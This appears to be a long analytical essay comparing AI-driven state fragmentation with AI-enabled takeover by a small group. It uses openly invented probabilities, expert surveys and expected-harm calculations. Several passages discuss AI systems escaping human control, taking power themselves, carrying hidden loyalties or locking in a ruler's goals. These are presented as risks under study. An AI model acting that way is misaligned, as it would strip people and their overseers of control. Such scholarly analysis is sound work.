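The example depends on the follower staying a full unit behind. If the follower halved the gap by copying the leader, the ratio at *t* = 2 would be about 16 instead of 150. A follower can easily copy a model but needs years to copy the leader's chip factories and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the leader could use its temporary advantage to secure minerals, patents and sites for power generation before others saw their value.

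### The case for fragmentation

The case for fragmentation depends on AI spreading rapidly, attacks getting cheaper and governments responding slowly. A government can usually cope with any one of these. It can defeat cheap drones if it buys cheap interceptors, and it can survive the spread of hacking tools if its offices install security patches. When all three happen together, attackers could get each new ability before the government has bought or installed the defence.

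Suppose armed groups get a new ability seven months after the leading developers do. If a ministry starts work on a defence when the developers get the ability, and needs two years to fund, buy and install it, the country is exposed for 17 months. By the end of that time, attackers will probably have something newer. If the ministry needs only six months, the defence is ready before the armed groups have the ability. The outcome therefore depends as much on a country's procurement rules as on its AI models.

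Some people who think AI will take a long time to change society accept part of this argument. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. They also think that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier abilities within months, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.

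AI could help local actors to govern as well as fight. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *Before Leviathan Wakes* (May 2026) suggests that AI may one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make "new architectures of civilization" possible. A warlord could use AI to tax a valley, for example, without finding dozens of honest officials. Davidson and colleagues' argument about rulers who no longer need human cooperation therefore applies to local rulers as well as national ones.

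The case for fragmentation is weakest at the step from damaging a government to replacing it. AI has made break-ins cheaper in tests, but no armed group has been documented using it to win and hold territory. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a non-state actor could build an automated army from scratch, but the one they describe as able to do so very rapidly is a company at the technological frontier. Such a company would be better placed to take over a country than to split off a province.

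### Both, in different places

The most advanced AI can become harder to build even as it gets easier to match earlier models. According to Davidson and colleagues, the cost of developing a frontier model has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by two-thirds a year.

If a frontier model costs $1 billion today and both trends continue, a frontier model will cost about $16 billion in three years. Matching today's model will then cost about $37 million, if the price of computing stays the same. The invented government couldn't afford the new frontier model even with its whole $10 billion security budget. The movement could match today's model with a little over a third of its annual budget, if it could find the chips and researchers. More likely, another developer would train such a model and publish it.

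Both trends can therefore continue at once, as Suleyman expects. A few companies and governments could pull further ahead of everyone else while militias gained abilities that only large states had a few years earlier. Concentration would matter most in countries with frontier developers, such as the United States, and fragmentation in countries whose governments can barely defend themselves against today's threats, such as some in the Sahel.

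### If adoption is slow

Kapoor and Narayanan expect neither outcome to arrive suddenly. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. Before a new ability changes the economy, companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. If he is right, any fall in wages and tax revenue will be slow, and governments will have time to write rules for AI in the army and civil service.

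But slow adoption doesn't delay everyone equally. Attackers can avoid most of the delay, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, and so can AI developers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has access, and perhaps never to release them to the public. A company could automate its own research while hospitals and courts were still testing older models. Slow adoption could then make both fragmentation and takeover more likely, because it would mostly delay the institutions that have to defend themselves.

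Kapoor and Narayanan propose countering misuse through resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of trying to keep dangerous AI away from everyone. In May 2026 they defended this approach against the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their account of AI's slow economic effects, but he argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities its developers didn't foresee, which could justify extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from releasing models.

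Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such measures restrict people who have done no harm, often before there is clear evidence of danger, and may bypass normal democratic procedures. Emergency powers adopted to contain criminals could also help a leader who wanted to stay in office. But Kapoor and Narayanan also blame a sclerotic American government for failing to invest in resilience, and extra time helps only if the government uses it.

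They have also become more cautious about self-improving AI. O'Reilly earlier quoted their view that adoption would be slow even if such AI arrived. In a talk that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improving AI. He still wasn't very worried about that possibility. Critics are more worried, and *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the thesis is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that explains its popularity, it doesn't show that the thesis is wrong.

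### A chain of probabilities

Putting a number on each step shows how much a ranking depends on guesses. The values below are made up and apply to the invented country over the next 20 years. Each is the chance that a step happens, given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Steps to fragmentation | Chance | Steps to takeover by a small group | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movement gets useful AI | 0.6 | A small group gets exclusive access to much better AI | 0.4 |
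| The government loses its advantage and the country breaks up | 0.2 | The group tries to seize power | 0.3 |
| Nobody reunites the country within ten years | 0.4 | The attempt succeeds | 0.3 |
| All three | 4.8% | All three | 3.6% |

The chance that the movement has a useful model and the chance that a few officials in the capital have exclusive use of one need not add up to 1. Both could happen if the officials' model were a different, better one than the movement's copy.

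On these estimates, fragmentation is slightly more likely than takeover. But if the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the chance of takeover rises to 6%, making it the more likely outcome. Nobody can tell which of those figures is right, so a ranking this close deserves little weight. Other steps are just as uncertain. For example, if the government's chance of losing its advantage is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the chance of fragmentation falls to 2.4%.

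The first chain can be roughly checked against the historical rate of state collapse. At that rate, a typical country has about a 6% chance of collapsing within 20 years from any cause. Adding 4.8 percentage points for AI implies that AI will nearly double the risk, though the comparison is inexact because the 4.8 points also include milder forms of fragmentation.

The chains also leave out the ways one outcome can lead to the other. In the original version, the chance of a failed attempt to seize power is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 8.4%, more than twice the chance of a successful one. A failed attempt can split an army, as one did in Spain in 1936. If a quarter of the failures divided the country for ten years or more, they would add 2.1 percentage points to the chance of fragmentation.

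There is also a 7.2% chance that the country breaks up and somebody reunites it within ten years. If a third of those reunifications put a small group with AI in charge, they would add 2.4 percentage points to the chance of takeover. Counting both routes, and assuming they don't overlap with the original ones, the chance of fragmentation is 6.9% and the chance of takeover is 6%. Preventing coups would therefore reduce the risk of fragmentation too.

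### Which countries to count

The same probabilities can support opposite conclusions. Suppose the world has 50 weak states of 20 million people each, and two states with frontier developers and 850 million people each. Each weak state has a 4.8% chance of fragmenting, each state with frontier developers has a 3.6% chance of takeover, and the chances are independent.

| What a forecaster counts | Fragmentation of weak states | Takeover of frontier states |
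|---|---|---|
| One state named in advance | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| At least one state | 91% | 7% |
| Expected number of states | 2.4 | 0.07 |
| Expected number of people living in those states | 48 million | 61 million |

By these estimates, AI is almost certain to break up a state somewhere, but slightly more people are expected to live under takeover than under fragmentation. If whoever took over a frontier state went on to rule all 8 billion people, the expected number living under such a takeover would rise from 61 million to about 570 million. Davidson and colleagues worry most about a coup in the leading AI country because its leaders might be able to dominate every other country.

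The chances also differ between countries. Davidson told AXRP that autocracies such as China and Russia are at very large risk of takeover, because their rulers already hold much of the power that a plotter elsewhere would have to win. Weak states are also at risk, because a president without a domestic AI industry could buy loyal AI systems from abroad. Davidson expects China would eventually sell them to autocracies even if American companies refused.

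Fragmentation is probably more likely in a poor country that already has an insurgency and a small tax base, because a movement there needs only a modest gain in power to break away. In the United States or China, no local actor has nearly as much money or as many weapons as the government, and a few organisations already control the best AI. Centralised takeover is probably more likely than fragmentation in those countries, although it may still be unlikely.

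### What surveys and forecasters have said

Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that some conditions for a coup are likely, such as a handful of companies leading AI, but that perhaps two steps each have about a 40% chance. Together, those two steps have a 16% chance, and any doubt about the other conditions would lower it. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because either a company or the government could carry out a coup. He gave a similar figure for takeover by AI systems themselves.

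The notes to the Cognitive Revolution interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson* give the likelihood of AI-enabled coups as 10% over 30 years. That is about 0.35% a year, almost the same as the historical rate of state collapse in a typical country. The similarity means little, because the coup figure is a guess about a future technology, while the collapse rate is calculated from past events.

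MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, just over half gave at least a 10% chance that losing control of AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The question didn't cover people using AI to seize a state, or states breaking up.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran a survey from April to June 2026 that came closer to asking about state fragmentation and centralised takeover. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% of respondents expected two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and non-state actors. Few respondents were undecided, with only 10% choosing a position near the middle of the scale.

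The narrow majority expecting spread may depend on who answered. CFR invited its own members and those of partner organisations by email, and doesn't claim that they represent experts in general. Of the respondents who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older, and only 32% of that group expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. If the three main age groups were weighted equally, about 49% would expect concentration.

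In CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, nearly 70% of respondents thought frontier AI companies would gain more political leverage than any other kind of non-state actor. Armed groups and criminal networks were also possible answers, so this is some evidence that experts worry more about companies than militias. But only 5% thought countries' own institutions would keep pace with AI, which supports one part of the case for fragmentation. Brandt and Segal use "fragmentation" to mean governments adopting competing rules for AI, which can happen without any state losing territory.

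None of these surveys or forecasts compares state fragmentation with takeover, and discussion of AI pays much more attention to concentration of power. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines: the dominance doctrine, one in which humans lose control of superintelligence, and one in which AI replaces workers without overturning the existing order. None is mainly about states breaking up. This may be because experts think fragmentation is unlikely or because they have given it little thought.

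### What should change an estimate

An observation should change a forecast substantially only if it is much more likely in one future than in another. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of fragmentation at 4.8% and then learns that an armed group has used AI for a year to collect taxes and settle disputes. If this is four times as likely in a future where the country breaks up as in one where it stays whole, the estimate should rise to about 17%. A rise in drone attacks might be only 1.2 times as likely, because armed groups buy cheap drones in many countries that stay whole, and should then raise the 4.8% estimate only to 5.7%.

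A single new model should rarely change an estimate much. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, a guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology questioned how reliable people's evidence could be if one product changed their view of where AI was heading. Evidence about who controls AI and how they use it is usually more informative.

| Observation | Effect on the estimates | Why |
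|---|---|---|
| Companies keep their best models to themselves for years instead of months | Raises takeover | A few people have abilities that nobody else can match or check |
| A government takes over a leading AI company | Raises takeover | One authority controls both the army and the best AI |
| An army buys most of its autonomous weapons from one supplier, or makes them answer to one office | Raises takeover | Fewer people could refuse an unlawful order |
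| Outside auditors test the best models and several companies supply the army | Lowers takeover | A hidden loyalty is easier to find and affects fewer weapons |
| Open-weight models match the frontier and stay level with it | Raises fragmentation, lowers takeover | Local actors get better AI and exclusive access is harder to keep |
| A movement with a small fraction of the government's budget takes a city and holds it, with AI doing work it couldn't have done itself | Raises fragmentation | AI has helped to turn attacks into lasting rule |
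| Poor governments install repairs and cheap drone defences within months | Lowers fragmentation | Attackers lose the period in which the government is exposed |

CFR's respondents agreed with some of these judgements, at least about who would be able to build frontier AI. More than 60% thought that the nationalisation of a leading company would concentrate this ability, and more than 65% thought that a major open-source release would spread it. More than 60% also expected a serious AI accident to concentrate it, probably because governments would tighten their control. But if the accident showed that a weak government couldn't protect its people, it could strengthen that government's local rivals.

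## Which outcome would do more harm

Judging the risk of fragmentation or takeover requires estimating how harmful each would be, as well as how likely. The harm depends mainly on how many people die, how much freedom the survivors lose, how far the damage spreads and whether anyone can undo it.

### Deaths, freedom, spread and recovery

Death tolls don't clearly show which outcome is worse. War and famine killed millions of people in warlord China, but the famine of 1959 to 1961, under a government that ruled the whole country, killed tens of millions. Mao Zedong's officials forced farmers across China into communes and kept collecting grain while people starved. A warlord could have made that mistake only in his own provinces. But most rulers make no such mistake, and many coups kill almost nobody. Central control seems to widen the range of possible death tolls more than it raises the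 typical one.

A takeover can leave people with safe streets and working courts but no say in government. In a fragmented country, they may lose all three, though some can escape a bad ruler by moving to a neighbouring territory. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose control without anyone else gaining it. A trader who can't get his goods past five checkpoints has lost control in this sense, even if none of the five commanders wanted to ruin him.

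Fragmentation harms other countries through refugees, smuggled weapons and terrorism. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study of 197 countries between 1973 and 2003, which found that chronically failing states were more likely to host groups that attacked abroad. They also cite figures showing that 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict, which suggests that most of the violence stays near where it starts. The effects of a takeover in a small country would probably stay there too, but someone who took over a country that leads in AI might go on to dominate the rest of the world.

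*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates disasters that people can recover from, however severe, from three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. Disempowered people might live in comfort, but they would have lost their influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. Recovery doesn't require restoring the old institutions, so a country that ends up as several peaceful states has recovered. The breakup of one country is therefore very unlikely to be permanent in this sense. A takeover isn't permanent either, unless it leads to lock-in, which opponents can't undo.

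### The case that takeover is worse

No dictatorship has yet achieved lock-in. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian governments were good at surviving revolts but bad at surviving a change of leader. After Stalin and Mao died in power, their successors relaxed the system. Citizens and officials could also compare their lives with those in freer countries. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

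AI could remove these ways out. If one ruler dominated every other country, there would be no freer neighbour. His AI systems could also keep pursuing his goals after he died. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that digital systems could copy their goals exactly and check the copies for errors, so a set of goals might survive for millions of years. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

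The argument for lock-in depends on someone knowing how to give an AI system stable goals. A ruler who got this wrong might lose power to the system, whose rule could be just as permanent. A ruler might also change his mind, or leave the system to heirs who disagree about what he wanted. Permanent rule therefore looks possible, but the argument gives little basis for estimating how many takeovers would lead to it.

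People could also lose power permanently without a coup, by handing one decision after another to machines. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation isn't a permanent loss while people can still replace the system, and that each step towards permanence needs its own evidence.

### The case that disorder is worse

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

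Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In his optimistic version, governments would have had to ban common materials, raid homes and watch everyone, and many cities would still have burned. In his pessimistic version, societies would have split into factions that fought civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build a bomb any more.

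Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to prevent almost every serious crime.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need all countries to cooperate.
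- People have varied motives, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population.

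A calculation with made-up numbers shows how AI could increase the danger. If one person in ten million would devastate civilisation given the chance, the world has about 800 such people. If one person in 10,000 has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is 0.08. If AI gives one person in ten the skill, the expected number rises to 80.

Fragmentation weakens policing wherever it happens, while a ruler with complete global surveillance could end the semi-anarchic condition. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to fear disorder more than central control. That reason is weaker for ordinary fragmentation. A warlord who lives off local taxes has no wish to destroy civilisation, and attackers can already hide in dozens of weakly governed places, so one more broken country may add little to the danger.

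Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He also recognises that the surveillance needed to stabilise a vulnerable world could help despots. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* concedes that he offers only one consideration in favour of surveillance and global government, to be weighed against others, but disputes his claim about mass surveillance. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

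Surveillance protects the world only if it reaches every country, since an attacker needs just one place to work. Democracies might agree to watch their own citizens under strict rules, but they would have to trust every other government to do the same.

A different objection is that oppression may create the people Bostrom fears. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The novel isn't evidence of how large the effect is. But if the effect is real, a ruler who doubled the number of willing attackers would have to stop twice as many of them to keep the risk the same. Ćirković suggests supplementing Bostrom's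 policies by mapping dangerous technologies before anyone invents them and helping people leave extremist movements.

### How smaller wars could cause larger disasters

Kempkey and colleagues examine whether violence in places like Sudan could lead to a global catastrophe. They study "non-great-power conflict", meaning any war that isn't between great powers, including civil wars and proxy wars. They test whether such conflict contributes far less to catastrophic risk than great-power war does, or whether the two are within a factor of ten. Their three hypotheses are that these smaller conflicts make great-power war more likely, raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and raise the expected harm from people losing control of advanced AI.

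For great-power war they use two models. The first follows individual conflicts:

risk = rate of smaller conflicts × chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance of escalation × (1 − chance of de-escalation)

The result is an expected number of great-power wars a year, because the first term is a rate, although Kempkey and colleagues call it a probability. Suppose there are three relevant conflicts a year, great powers join opposite sides in 20% of them, 5% of those escalate, and diplomats defuse 90% of the escalations. That gives 0.003 wars a year, or one in about 330 years. If great powers join opposite sides in 30% of conflicts and diplomats defuse only 80% of escalations, the expected number triples.

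The second model covers damage to the general climate between great powers:

risk = instability multiplier × normal rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

A multiplier of 1 means that smaller wars have no effect. Kempkey and colleagues judge only whether AI would push it up or down.

The main evidence against the first model is the Cold War, when dozens of proxy conflicts produced no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but leaders managed it, with hours to decide and well-practised ways of talking to each other. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in roughly eight years. AI could give leaders less time to decide and fill a crisis with convincing fakes, although it could also improve early warning.

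The absence of direct war in past proxy conflicts is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If there were 50 independent proxy conflicts, each with a 5% chance of leading to war, there would still be about an 8% chance that none did. The record is also clean only if it excludes Korea, where Chinese and American armies fought each other for more than two years.

For terrorism, expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the severity of a successful attack, so a 20% rise in each would raise expected harm by 73%. People in war zones gain practical skills that a downloaded model can't fully replace. AI could also help with planning, though attacks would still be hard to carry out. Groups with close ties to local people may avoid mass killing because they need recruits and support.

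Kempkey and colleagues give no formula for loss of control because they think one would be falsely precise. They think governments at war may deploy AI before checking it properly, and a state short of officials may give AI more authority. A failure could then be hard to notice, hard to trace to the AI and hard to stop. Stopping it would be hardest in a fragmented country, where there might be no single authority able to enter the data centre. But commanders may avoid unpredictable systems because mistakes in war do so much harm.

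| Hypothesis | Pathway | Judgement as AI advances | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | Great powers back opposite sides | Somewhat likely to raise the risk | Higher for direction than size |
| Great-power war | Smaller wars shift alliances and spread disinformation | Likely to be destabilising | Higher for direction than size |
| Great-power war | Battlefields become testing grounds for military AI | Faster arms competition likely, more war plausible but uncertain | High that AI weapons spread, much lower that war follows |
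| Catastrophic terrorism | Fighters and states pass on skills from war zones | More success highly likely, more attempts unlikely, greater severity a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Catastrophic terrorism | AI helps to plan attacks | More attempts and success likely, greater severity a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Catastrophic terrorism | AI helps groups to coordinate | More attempts, success and severity each a realistic possibility | Low |
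| Loss of control | Governments deploy AI hastily | Plausible but highly conditional | No rating |
| Loss of control | Weakened institutions give AI more authority | Plausible but dependent on context | No rating |
| Loss of control | Failures become harder to detect and stop | Plausible but uncertain | No rating, most speculative |

The verbal ratings come from a scale used by British intelligence analysts, on which "likely" means about 55 to 75% and a "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50%. Some of the judgements about great-power war are harder to interpret because they use "somewhat likely", which is not on the scale. Each rating gives the chance that a risk rises by any amount, whether 1% or tenfold.

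Kempkey and colleagues say their evidence gives little support to the view that smaller wars matter far less, at least for great-power war and terrorism. But they estimate neither the size of these effects nor the risk of great-power war, which limits what the paper can conclude about whether the two risks are within a factor of ten of each other. Their argument also depends on capable AI spreading to weaker states and armed groups, which they don't try to forecast. The pathways share causes, especially this spread, so adding up their risks could count the same danger twice.

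The paper is useful here mainly for its list of ways a broken country could harm the rest of the world. It doesn't compare fragmentation with takeover. The category it covers also includes wars between intact states, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the source of much of its evidence on military AI.

### An expected-harm calculation

The expected harm of an outcome is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. In the invented country, the made-up chances over 20 years were 4.8% for fragmentation and 3.6% for takeover by a small group. Let one unit be the harm of one year under a takeover. Suppose fragmentation lasts 30 years and does three units of harm a year, because more people die. Its expected harm is then 0.048 × 3 × 30, or about 4.3 units.

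If every takeover lasts 40 years, the expected harm from takeover is 0.036 × 40, or 1.4 units, about a third as much. If one takeover in ten instead lasts 1,000 years, the average length rises to 136 years and the expected harm to 4.9 units. A 1,000-year takeover has only a 0.36% chance, but it accounts for nearly three-quarters of that expected harm.

The ranking reverses again if fragmentation leads to something permanent often enough. Suppose one fragmentation in 20 ends in a takeover that lasts 1,000 years. This adds 0.048 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 2.4 units, and brings the total for fragmentation to 6.7. The two outcomes would be equally bad if about one fragmentation in 80 ended this way. A terrorist attack or great-power war that did 1,000 units of harm would have the same effect, so the pathways in Kempkey and colleagues' paper matter even if each is improbable.

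| Assumptions | Fragmentation | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Every takeover lasts 40 years | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| One takeover in a hundred lasts 1,000 years | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| One takeover in ten lasts 1,000 years | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| The same, and one fragmentation in 20 leads to a 1,000-year takeover | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| One takeover in ten lasts 1,000 years, but each year's harm counts 2% less than the year before | 3.3 | 1.1 |

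The last row shows how much the comparison depends on the moral weight given to harm in the distant future. Someone who gives it less weight will mostly care about the next few decades, when fragmentation does more damage in this example, while someone who counts every generation equally will worry most about lock-in. The three-to-one ratio is also a value judgement, because it weighs deaths against lost freedom.

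### Measures that trade one risk for the other

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that publishing models would stop a few companies from holding all the power. Publishing a model's weights does make it harder for anyone to keep exclusive access to the model, but whoever owns the most chips can still run the most copies. Publication therefore gives only partial protection against takeover, and it can't be undone.

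Hendrycks and colleagues prefer limits on access. They want chips to be tracked, and they want companies to check customers and block malicious use. They rely on rivals to deter any state from using its lead to dominate the world, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would sabotage a dangerous AI project by hacking it or, at the extreme, by attacking its data centres. This threat might deter a government that wanted to rule other countries, but it would do little against a coup at home, because the data centres would look the same from abroad whoever was giving the orders. Sabotage could also start a war, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend giving clear warnings beforehand and building data centres far from cities.

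A single national project would be easier to guard than several companies because the best models would be under one security system. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for a government-led project in *Situational Awareness* (2024), partly because he thought private companies couldn't keep foreign spies out. But whoever controlled the project would face no domestic rival with comparable AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a project would also invite sabotage.

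Under shared control, several parties would have to agree before anyone could use a frontier system for something dangerous. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent institutions access to the most capable systems to protect against coups. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international version, in which a consortium of countries would be the only developer of the most advanced AI.

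Suppose each controller has a 10% chance of joining a plot, and each site that stores the model has a 5% chance a year of having it stolen. If three independent controllers must all agree, the chance that all of them join the plot is 0.1%. But if each keeps a full copy, the yearly chance that at least one is stolen rises from 5% to 14%. The controllers could avoid much of this added risk by keeping one encrypted copy and dividing the key among themselves, but a single refusal could then block an urgent defence.

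Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called for "d/acc" in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy, and "acc" means acceleration. He wants developers to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as secure software and better protection against airborne disease. This is the measure most likely to reduce both risks, because it makes attacks harder whoever launches them. But it can't remove the trade-off completely. Cheap interceptors that protect a town from a militia would also protect a breakaway ruler from the national army, which could help keep a country divided.

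| Measure | How it lowers one risk | How it may raise the other | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Takeover: a small group can't easily keep capable AI to itself | Fragmentation: armed groups get models that nobody can recall | Zuckerberg in 2024 |
| Limits on access | Fragmentation: armed groups get fewer chips and weaker models | Takeover: those who still have access face less resistance | Hendrycks and colleagues |
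| A single national project | Fragmentation: one well-guarded project leaks less | Takeover: one chain of command controls the best AI | Aschenbrenner |
| Shared control of frontier systems | Takeover: a plot needs several independent parties | Fragmentation: more copies to steal, or deadlock when the state needs to act | Davidson and colleagues; Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis |
| Investment in defence (d/acc) | Both: attacks become harder for militias and plotters alike | Fragmentation: breakaway rulers can defend themselves too. Takeover: a ruler could misuse monitoring built for defence | Buterin |
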